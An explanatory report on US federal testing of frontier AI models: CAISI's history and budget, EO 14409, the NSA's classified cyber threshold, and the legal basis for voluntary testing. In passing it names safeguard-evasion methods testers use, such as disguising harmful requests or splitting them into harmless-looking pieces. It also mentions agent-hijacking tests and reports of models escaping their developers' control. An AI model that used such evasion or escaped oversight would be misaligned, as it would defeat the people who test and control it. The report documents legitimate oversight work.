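# Federal testing of frontier AI models in the United States: who does it, under what law, and how

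## What federal model testing is and how it began

Federal agencies in the United States test frontier AI models for abilities that could endanger national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. Because it is general-purpose, the same model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. A developer who tries to improve its programming may also make it better at hacking.

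A small unit of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does much of the testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency with no general power to regulate companies. CAISI tests models before their developers release them to customers or the public, which is called pre-deployment evaluation, and it also tests models already on the market. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public had never seen, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing before release is useful because the developer can still change the model, add protections or hold it back. After release the developer has fewer options, especially if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system),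 since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Capability tests measure what a model can do, while safeguard tests measure how well its protections stop people from misusing it. These protections include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running separate programs, called classifiers, that detect and block dangerous outputs.

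Safeguards interfere with capability tests. If a model declines to write an attack program, the tester still does not know whether it could have written one. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. The underlying ability matters even when the public version has strong protections, because users may find a way around them or the developer may relax them for some customers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, openly relaxes them for qualifying security professionals through a three-tier programme it has run since October 2026.

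A spring 2026 test by the British government's AI Security Institute, which does similar work to CAISI's, shows how capability testing works. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated corporate network that the institute's researchers built, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. They estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. They gave the model access to the network, directed it to attack, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, and the institute expects that a higher limit would have improved it further.

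A score therefore depends partly on the tester. Specialists use the word elicitation for the prompts, tools, attempts and computing time a tester gives a model to bring out its full ability. If a tester is sparing with these, a low score is poor evidence that the model is harmless.

In a safeguard test, the evaluator usually tries to defeat the model's protections, for example by disguising a harmful request or splitting it into pieces that look innocent. Safeguard and capability results have to be read together, because weak safeguards matter little on a model that cannot do much harm, but the safety of releasing a model that can carry out a network attack depends on them.

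### Agreements, executive orders and statutes

Who may run such a test, and whether a company can refuse, depends on the kind of legal instrument behind it.

CAISI tests unreleased American models under agreements that bind the parties that sign them to the terms they accept. A developer that has not signed an agreement has no obligations to CAISI under one.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can use one to direct an agency to build a test or offer companies a procedure, but only under powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted. A later president can revoke the order by signing a new one.

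A statute is an act of Congress. It can place duties on private companies, set penalties for breaking them, and give an agency new powers. It normally stays in force until Congress changes it.

A recent order on terminology shows the limits of what a president can do alone. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the change covers correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents of the executive branch. It does not change statutes, and the order defines its new term by citing the definition of artificial intelligence that Congress had already written into the United States Code.

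The same order led to name changes. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) on NIST's website, with nearly the same list of duties as before. The National Security Agency now has a Super Intelligence Security Center, and the NSA (2026) announced in October that the center had joined CAISSI and other bodies in issuing advice on security incidents. Agreements and evaluations from before the order use the name CAISI, so anyone searching for documents needs both names.

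### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The unit began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up in November 2023, days after President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, to require developers to report to the government on their most powerful models. The institute relied instead on developers' consent, and in August 2024 it announced its first research and testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI.

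President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and issued Executive Order 14179 the same month. New Space Economy's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Promote Advanced AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the new order as removing regulatory barriers to American leadership in AI. The institute, which had started under Biden's order, continued after the revocation, as did its working relationships with the two companies.

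On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) criticizes "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", though most of the mandate it gives CAISI concerns national security. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." It was also to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems, including the possibility of backdoors (hidden ways in), and to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

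Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) interpreted the removal of "safety" from the name as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and global competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. MacKenzie's reading has proved more accurate about testing itself, because CAISI kept evaluating American models before release. But Carvao was right about the wider purpose. Much of the new mandate concerns foreign competitors and standards that help industry, and the risks it lists are weapons and intrusions.

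In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which had three pillars: faster innovation, domestic infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. CAISI later renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the plan and Lutnick's directions. Up to this point, testing was a modest technical service within a policy aimed mainly at speeding up AI.

### Mythos and the turn of spring 2026

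On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this decision to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker crash a computer, steal from it or take it over. In a few weeks, Anthropic's researchers had used Mythos to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, or flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser and in much other software.

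One of these flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, even though automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. Mythos also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could gain complete control of the machine.

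To use a flaw in an attack, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a working method of taking advantage of it. Mythos improved on earlier models more at writing exploits than at finding flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a repeat of an experiment that Anthropic had run with its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. When given flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced them 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos one evening to find a flaw that would let them run code on a remote machine, and by morning it had produced a complete exploit.

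Carlini and colleagues add that Anthropic had not specifically trained Mythos to hack, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If that is right, other developers could expect their models to gain the same ability as they improve, even if the developers don't intend it.

Anthropic withheld Mythos from public release and gave it to a group of companies and organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others also received access. Anthropic gave them the model so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable one, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

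The announcement also made Anthropic look both formidable and responsible. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called it "very much a PR play" and criticised reporters for repeating the company's talking points. The claims were hard to check at first because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched in April, so Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. For many, it published only cryptographic hashes, which let outsiders confirm later what the company had found by then.

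Outside evidence supports the central claim, with limits. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access to the network, but that the tests could not show whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which drew on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, Epoch AI judged the model a major advance in developing exploits.

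Federal officials were concerned because government agencies, banks and hospitals run on the operating systems and browsers in which Mythos had found flaws. Anthropic, which was already discussing the model with US officials, warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. Anthropic had also made its own decision to withhold Mythos, and another developer with an equally capable model might release it.

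CAISI responded within weeks, announcing new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first, and noted reports from the day before that the White House was considering some form of clearance for new models. Some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it.

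The White House prepared an executive order and invited technology executives to a signing on May 21, but Trump called it off hours beforehand. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the reversal to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted." Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China.

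On June 2 he signed a revised version. The signing was private this time, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR calls the order scaled back, while Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. Both descriptions are fair, since the main change Lennett identifies is to a time limit. The draft would have let developers give the government access to certain models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other chosen partners, and the signed order cut this to 30. Despite the talk of an FDA, the draft never contained compulsory approval, and both versions expressly ruled out using the order to create a mandatory licence.

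The signed text is Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns defence against cyberattack. Trump told agencies to strengthen military and civilian government systems, to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, and to form a clearinghouse with industry for finding and patching flaws. One section covers model testing. It provides for a classified process to measure models' hacking ability and a voluntary way for the government to get early access to models. The section is narrower than CAISI's remit, which also includes biological and chemical risks.

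As of early December 2026, federal testing of unreleased models still depends on the developers' consent. On September 29, the White House reaffirmed that it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them when it presented an accord with the industry alongside the renaming order, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The testing methods are also still developing, and NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. A test first requires an agency with the staff and legal authority to run it. The agency and the developer agree on the terms of access, and the developer hands over the model or opens a connection to it. Evaluators then choose the tasks, decide how much elicitation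 to use, run the model and score the results. They report to the developer and sometimes to the public. The developer then decides, at times under government pressure, whether to release the model, restrict it or add safeguards. Any outside review of the testers' work comes last.

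## Which agencies test models, and with what staff and money

No single federal agency is in charge of testing AI models. CAISI does much of the practical work. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified standard to decide whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model" under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. Several other bodies supply experts, help set that standard, or use the test results to defend computer networks.

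| Body | Part in model testing | Source of authority |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce Department, inside NIST) | Leads unclassified tests of American and foreign models for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Directions from the Commerce Secretary; agreements with developers |
| NSA (Department of War) | Helps build the classified cyber test; its director designates covered frontier models | EO 14409 |
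| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (Homeland Security) | Helps build the classified cyber test; advises on designations | EO 14409 |
| Treasury | Helps build the classified cyber test; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws | EO 14409 |
| National Cyber Director and White House science adviser | Advise on the test and on designations | EO 14409 |
| Energy Department, including its nuclear security administration | Lends experts to CAISI's task force; holds the government's nuclear weapons knowledge | Its existing nuclear duties; task force membership |

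### CAISI

A developer would normally approach CAISI first, because the Commerce Department has made it industry's main government contact for testing. Press reports since October often use the centre's current name, CAISSI.

In a March briefing, NIST (2026) divided CAISI's tests into four groups. Automated tests measure general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. National security tests check for dangerous skills in hacking, chemistry and biology, with help from experts at other agencies. The third group is quick evaluations of leading Chinese models. The fourth measures how easily an attacker can hijack an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks on its own. For these tests, CAISI built its own copy of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files.

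The centre has research agreements with outside organisations such as RAND, SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon University and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Some of these agreements give CAISI access to private benchmarks, which are unpublished sets of test tasks. A wider consortium includes more than 290 organisations. CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, to help evaluate models that federal agencies may buy.

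CAISI's mandate gives it the lead only in unclassified evaluations. This limits what it can do alone, since a realistic test of weapons knowledge may need classified information just to mark the answers. The centre's agreements with developers partly solve this problem by allowing testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part, according to NIST.

A second group inside NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, evaluates whether AI systems are trustworthy. Its programmes cover generated text, images, video and code, including deepfakes. In July 2026 NIST added a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that it uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. The laboratory mostly studies how well systems work, while CAISI mostly studies whether they endanger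 national security. Their work overlaps because CAISI also runs general capability tests, so a company contacted by "NIST" about an evaluation may need to check which group is asking.

### The NSA and the classified cyber test

The NSA collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It is part of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.

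In EO 14409, Trump gave Treasury, War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The process must include a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides whether a model is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency.

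Mingyan Liu objects to this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu reads the order as having the NSA director both set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The order's wording is less clear. In the text the White House published, the three departments develop the process and the threshold together, and the phrase "such a determination" could refer to the threshold, the designation of a particular model, or both. On any of these readings, the NSA director makes the final decision on something important, and the public cannot see how the director reached it.

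The threshold is based only on cyber ability, so a model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below it and be CAISI's responsibility.

The government has not published the threshold or the test tasks. The amount the NSA spends on them is not public either, because the agency's budget is classified. The order provided no money. Trump made its implementation "subject to the availability of appropriations", so each agency has to find staff and computing time within funds Congress has already granted.

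### The cybersecurity agency, the Treasury and the White House

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, not to be confused with CAISI) helps protect civilian government networks and privately owned infrastructure. Under EO 14409, it helps build the classified test and advises the NSA director on which models to designate, but most of its work begins after a test. Trump gave it the job of getting security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, to public authorities and infrastructure operators.

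The Treasury has no history of testing AI models, but it is one of the three departments responsible for the classified process. It also leads the work to set up the order's clearinghouse for software flaws. It probably has these roles because banks are an attractive target for hackers and the Treasury already works with banks on security.

The three departments must consult two White House officials when they build the test, and the NSA director must consult both before making a determination. They are Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

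NIST has a weaker role in this process than CAISI's testing experience suggests. The departments must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, as they develop the test, but the order does not list NIST among the bodies the NSA director must consult about a determination.

The order provides for developers to "engage the Federal Government" to learn whether a model is covered, but it does not name an office to contact. CAISI is the natural place to start because it is industry's contact point, though it cannot tell developers whether a model is covered.

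### The Energy Department and nuclear risks

The Energy Department owns national laboratories with large supercomputers and secure facilities. Its National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia employ the people who design those weapons.

That expertise matters for judging a model's answers. If a model describes how to shape a weapon component, an evaluator without a security clearance may be unable to tell a real design from a plausible mistake. Even writing down the correct answer could break secrecy rules. The Energy Department is therefore much better suited to testing models for nuclear risks than CAISI, whose published list of risks omits nuclear weapons.

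The department nevertheless has a limited formal role in model testing. It belongs to the task force that CAISI chairs, and NIST lists it among the agencies with which CAISI develops and conducts evaluations. Section 3 of EO 14409, which covers model testing, does not name the department. The section lets the three lead departments coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate", so they can involve the laboratories but don't have to. Neither CISA nor the Energy Department has a public budget figure for frontier model testing comparable to CAISI's.

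### The interagency task force

In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) so that specialists from different agencies could work on the same models. The aim was to avoid having to hire a full team of weapons experts at a small measurement office. CAISI later took over as chair. By March 2026 the other members were the departments of Homeland Security (including CISA), Energy and War, the NSA, and the National Institutes of Health.

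According to NIST's March briefing, the group is meant to organise joint work on research and testing, use each agency's expertise in evaluations, and pass the findings to national security agencies that can use them. For example, a biologist from one agency might help CAISI decide whether a model's laboratory advice would work, and an intelligence agency might then use the finding in its own threat assessment.

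TRAINS was still working in May 2026. When CAISI announced its new testing agreements that month, NIST said that evaluators from across the government regularly gave feedback through the task force. Later evidence of its activity is weaker. Trump did not mention TRAINS in EO 14409, even though the order brought several of the task force's members together for a similar purpose, and CAISI's current web page describes cooperation with most of the same agencies without naming the group. These omissions don't establish that TRAINS is defunct, but anyone who needs its help could ask CAISI whether it still meets and whether the classified cyber work has moved elsewhere.

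### Which body handles which risk

Cyber risk causes the most confusion because four bodies handle different parts of it, and one model could easily involve all of them in the same month. A developer can ask CAISI to test how well its unreleased model can attack a network. Only the NSA director can decide whether the government will treat the model as a covered frontier model, and CAISI's result does not settle that decision. If the model has already found flaws in other companies' software, the developer can coordinate repairs through the Treasury's clearinghouse, and CISA can help the operators of vulnerable systems.

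CAISI has a clearer lead on biological and chemical risks, and can draw on specialists from the National Institutes of Health and other members of TRAINS. It also leads on foreign models. Nuclear questions belong with the Energy Department because of its expertise, but no public document on CAISI or EO 14409 assigns the department to test each new model for nuclear risks.

None of these mandates clearly covers a model that escapes its own developer's control. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes alarming reports of such models as the background to the voluntary safety pledge that Trump sought from AI companies in September. CAISI's agent tests address a different problem, in which an outsider takes over an agent that would otherwise work as intended. CAISI could probably take on the risk anyway, because its mandate lists cyber, biological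 and chemical dangers only as examples, after the words "such as". But the mandate doesn't require it to, and CAISI has to be selective because it has little money.

### CAISI's budget

Congress usually sets NIST's funding in a yearly spending law. An explanatory statement published with the law sets out how the agency should divide parts of the money. The federal fiscal year starts on October 1, so fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026.

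The AI Safety Institute had an initial budget of $10 million in March 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki page and so a weaker source than a budget document. For 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement. The statement accompanying the law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directs "up to $10,000,000" of this to expanding NIST's AI work through CAISI, so NIST could comply while spending less. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress seeking more money for the centre describe this ceiling as a $10 million allocation.

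NIST's own budget office puts CAISI's budget slightly higher, at $11.0 million before the increase the White House has requested for 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The table shows the office's figures in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | NIST total | NIST laboratory programmes | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | 1,157.0 | 857.2 | No separate figure |
| 2026, enacted | 1,847.1 | 843.9 | 11.0 |
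| 2027, White House request | 854.0 | 729.2 | 28.0 |
| 2027, House committee bill | 1,299.8 | 725.4 | No separate figure |

The 2026 total looks large because it includes $663.2 million for projects that members of Congress chose, many of them construction work outside NIST. Without those projects, NIST received $1,183.9 million, and just under 1% of that went to CAISI.

CAISI's funding has therefore hardly changed since 2024, while its work has grown. It had agreements with two American developers then and has now announced agreements with five. The White House request would add $17 million for testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysing Chinese models, and tracking general AI progress. But it would also cut NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%. CAISI is part of NIST and relies on it for standards work and administrative support.

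The House and Senate still have to agree on the funding. The House Appropriations Committee reported its bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), on May 15. According to a summary by the committee's Democrats, the bill would cut laboratory funding by $119 million, to $725 million, a slightly deeper cut than the White House proposed. NIST would then have to make larger cuts elsewhere in its laboratories to give CAISI the full $28 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a set of funding bills on November 12. The government is currently running on a temporary spending law that expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

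In June the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill could make the centre's position more secure, but it would only authorise spending up to a certain amount. Congress would still have to provide the funds through an appropriations law.

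### Staff and the comparison with Britain

No headcount for CAISI appears on its web page, in NIST's March briefing or in its June budget presentation. ABC News calls the centre "tiny" and mentions departures, and the budget also suggests a small office. If each employee cost $250,000 a year with benefits and overheads, a figure chosen only for illustration, a budget of $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing, laboratory work or outside contractors. Anthropic offered usage credits through Project Glasswing worth up to ten times CAISI's annual budget.

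The UK AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos in the spring, is much better funded. ABC News puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's yearly budget, which implies a budget of roughly $80 million. Even the $28 million request would bring CAISI to about a third of that. The same comparison isn't possible for staff without an American headcount.

The budget comparison exaggerates the difference between the two governments. CAISI's figure leaves out whatever the NSA spends on the classified cyber test and the time of specialists whom other agencies lend through TRAINS. But CAISI doesn't control those specialists' schedules. If a developer offers access to a model for two weeks and the right biologist is busy with other duties, the borrowed expertise is of little use. A larger permanent staff would make CAISI less dependent on whether other agencies' specialists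 are available.

### Directors and lines of command

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Elizabeth Kelly became its first head in February 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and held the post for less than a week. ABC News reports that the government fired the new director, and 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026) identifies him as Burns.

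Chris Fall was the next director and was in charge when CAISI announced its three new agreements in May. He resigned in July after three months, without a public explanation. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre for the time being. In early November, Raman was still running both CAISI and its parent agency, NIST, which has a budget of more than a billion dollars.

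CAISI's director formally reports to the head of NIST, who reports to the Commerce Secretary, but the actual chain of command appears to have changed. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news website The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross around April to manage the centre jointly with the department. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

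In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, but they are broadly consistent. Some critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it influence and money.

The change also affects the division of work with the NSA. Kratsios and Cairncross are the two White House officials whom the NSA director must consult before designating a covered frontier model. If they now also direct CAISI's senior staff, they are involved in both the unclassified tests and the classified one. That could help with the coordination problems, since they would see the results of both. It would also give them influence over two assessments that a developer might otherwise regard as independent of each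 other.

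## What law allows the government to test, and what it cannot compel

Federal agencies can test almost any frontier model that a developer agrees to hand over, but they have no general power to demand one. Congress gave NIST broad authority to do research and sign agreements, but it has not required developers to submit models for testing or to wait for approval before releasing them. Trump did not try to impose such a duty in EO 14409, and he would have needed a statute to do so.

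### NIST's authority to test

Congress created NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards to look after the country's official measurements. Its founding statute, now 15 U.S.C. 272, lets the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, help industry develop measurement methods, work out ways to test equipment and systems, and advise government and industry on technical problems. It also authorizes contracts and cooperative research.

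Congress added AI to NIST's mandate in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. Under *§ 278h–1* of the U.S. Code, NIST must advance standards, guidelines and methods for AI, and support a framework for managing AI risks. Its director may also support research on how well AI systems withstand attacks, and on benchmarks for "safety assurance". In 2022 Congress authorized testbeds, or controlled environments for experiments, to study what causes AI systems to fail and what leaves them open to attack.

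Most of CAISI's work fits within these powers. Measuring how easily an outsider can hijack an AI agent is close to what Congress described in the testbed provision. Testing whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons fits less clearly, because the section does not mention weapons. But the director may also support measurement research in "all other areas" that the director considers critical to trustworthy AI. A developer that has consented to a test also has little reason to challenge it.

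The section places no duties on private companies. NIST cannot use it to subpoena a model, inspect a data centre or fine a developer for refusing a test. Without an agreement, CAISI can still test a model that is already on the market by downloading its published weights or paying for access like any other customer, subject to the developer's licence terms.

Congress also authorised funding for this work, rising from $64 million in fiscal year 2021 to $93.7 million in 2025. It has not extended that schedule, but NIST's mandate continues. Congress often funds programmes whose authorisations have lapsed, and did so for NIST's AI work in 2026.

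### Cooperative research agreements

Federal laboratories often work with companies under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Under *§ 3710a* of the U.S. Code, the laboratory may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but it may not pay the company. The company may contribute the same things and money. The work must be specified research or development that fits the laboratory's mission. A CRADA suits model testing well because the developer supplies access to the model and engineers who know how it works, and CAISI supplies evaluators and test tasks.

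The main attraction for a developer is secrecy. The government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company during the work. The laboratory can also protect results from the joint research for up to five years, if they would have counted as confidential had the company supplied them. An agency can extend this to 30 years for information that needs longer protection to reach the market, such as some nuclear technology. The extension would rarely suit a finding that a model can help someone build a weapon, because nobody intends to sell such a finding, and the government would more likely classify it.

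The rules on inventions fit model testing less well, because Congress wrote them to help companies turn government research into products. A laboratory must offer its partner the option of an exclusive licence, in an agreed field, to inventions that laboratory employees make under the agreement. A developer could in principle get exclusive rights to a patented testing method that other companies wanted to use. But the government keeps its own licence, so CAISI could still use the method to test that developer's competitors.

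The statute also lets a laboratory use money from the company to hire staff who don't count against the agency's staffing limits. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, and CAISI could expand its testing with company money. But the company would then be paying the people who evaluate its model. Congress addressed this problem only in general terms, by telling agencies to review their conduct rules for conflicts of interest.

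The Energy Department's weapons laboratories follow a longer procedure because contractors run them. The department must approve both the agreement and a statement of the planned work, and has 30 days to respond, though it can waive these steps. A developer that wants a nuclear-risk test at Los Alamos or Livermore may need to allow time for these approvals.

NIST's AI mandate also lets CAISI use contracts and "other transactions" instead of a CRADA, on terms NIST's director considers appropriate. When the AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, it called them memoranda of understanding, a title that does not show which statute they rest on. A developer that wants the five-year protection should therefore make sure its agreement invokes section 3710a.

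### Whether Congress has established CAISI

As of early December 2026, no act of Congress had established CAISI by name. The Commerce Department set up the centre under its existing authority over NIST. A later secretary could rename it again, move its work elsewhere or close it, as long as the department spent its money as the law required.

Congress came closest to recognising the centre in its 2026 spending law, H.R. 6938. The House passed the bill 397 to 28, the Senate passed it 82 to 15, and Trump signed it on January 23, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The explanatory statement that accompanies the law directs spending of up to $10 million through CAISI. Section 4 of the law, printed in the Congressional Record's *Volume 172, Number 5* (2026), gives this statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a statement by a conference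 committee, the group that settles differences between House and Senate bills.

Agencies usually follow such statements because Congress controls their next budget, but in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) the Supreme Court treated spending guidance outside the statute itself as not legally binding. The 2026 statement is good evidence that Congress knew about CAISI and wanted it to have money, but it does not create the centre or give it any power over developers.

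Defence authorisation acts are another likely place for such a provision, because Congress passes one almost every year and often attaches unrelated measures. NIST's AI mandate became law in the act for fiscal year 2021. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for 2026. The major provisions they compiled concern the Pentagon's own use of AI, and none establishes CAISI.

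One of those provisions, section 1533, does require testing. The Pentagon must develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The requirement covers systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, but not those still confined to research and testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the user threshold could exclude some of the most powerful systems if only a few people have access to them. The section gives the Pentagon no power over developers that do not supply it.

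The House and Senate each released a version of the 2027 defence act on December 8, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Neither was yet law. The House version, the House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a division called "Other Matters" where Congress could place a measure on CAISI, so anyone relying on the centre's legal status should check the final act. Separate bills are pending in both chambers, including Obernolte's H.R. 9363, which passed committee 29 to 0, according to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*.

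### The legal force of EO 14409

Because an executive order directs federal officials, it can bind a private company only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president power over what the company is doing. In the leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had exceeded his power by ordering the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

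In the White House's published text of EO 14409, Trump cites his authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", the standard formula, and names no particular statute. That authority is enough to tell the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a test and offer companies a framework, but it would not be enough to make a developer take part.

Under section 3(c) of Trump's AI cybersecurity order, nothing in the section on model testing authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Preclearance means official approval before a company acts. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reads the clause as supporting the administration's stated commitment to a voluntary approach. Two other law firms' analyses, Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*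 (2026) and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), agree that the order imposes no licensing requirement.

But section 3(c) limits only how officials and courts may interpret one section of one order. Trump could sign a different order requiring approval, or Congress could pass a licensing law, without violating it. The clause covers licences, preclearances and permits, but leaves out some other requirements, such as a duty to report on a model. And in section 5 Trump preserved the powers that agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

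Section 5 also requires agencies to carry out the order consistently with existing law and within available funding, so they cannot use it to set aside a confidentiality statute. Under the same section, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Section 3(b) provides for "appropriate" confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property protections when a developer gives the government access to a model, but if the model leaked, the developer could not sue for breach of the order. It would need to rely on a contract or a statute, so developers have good reason to put the protections in a signed agreement.

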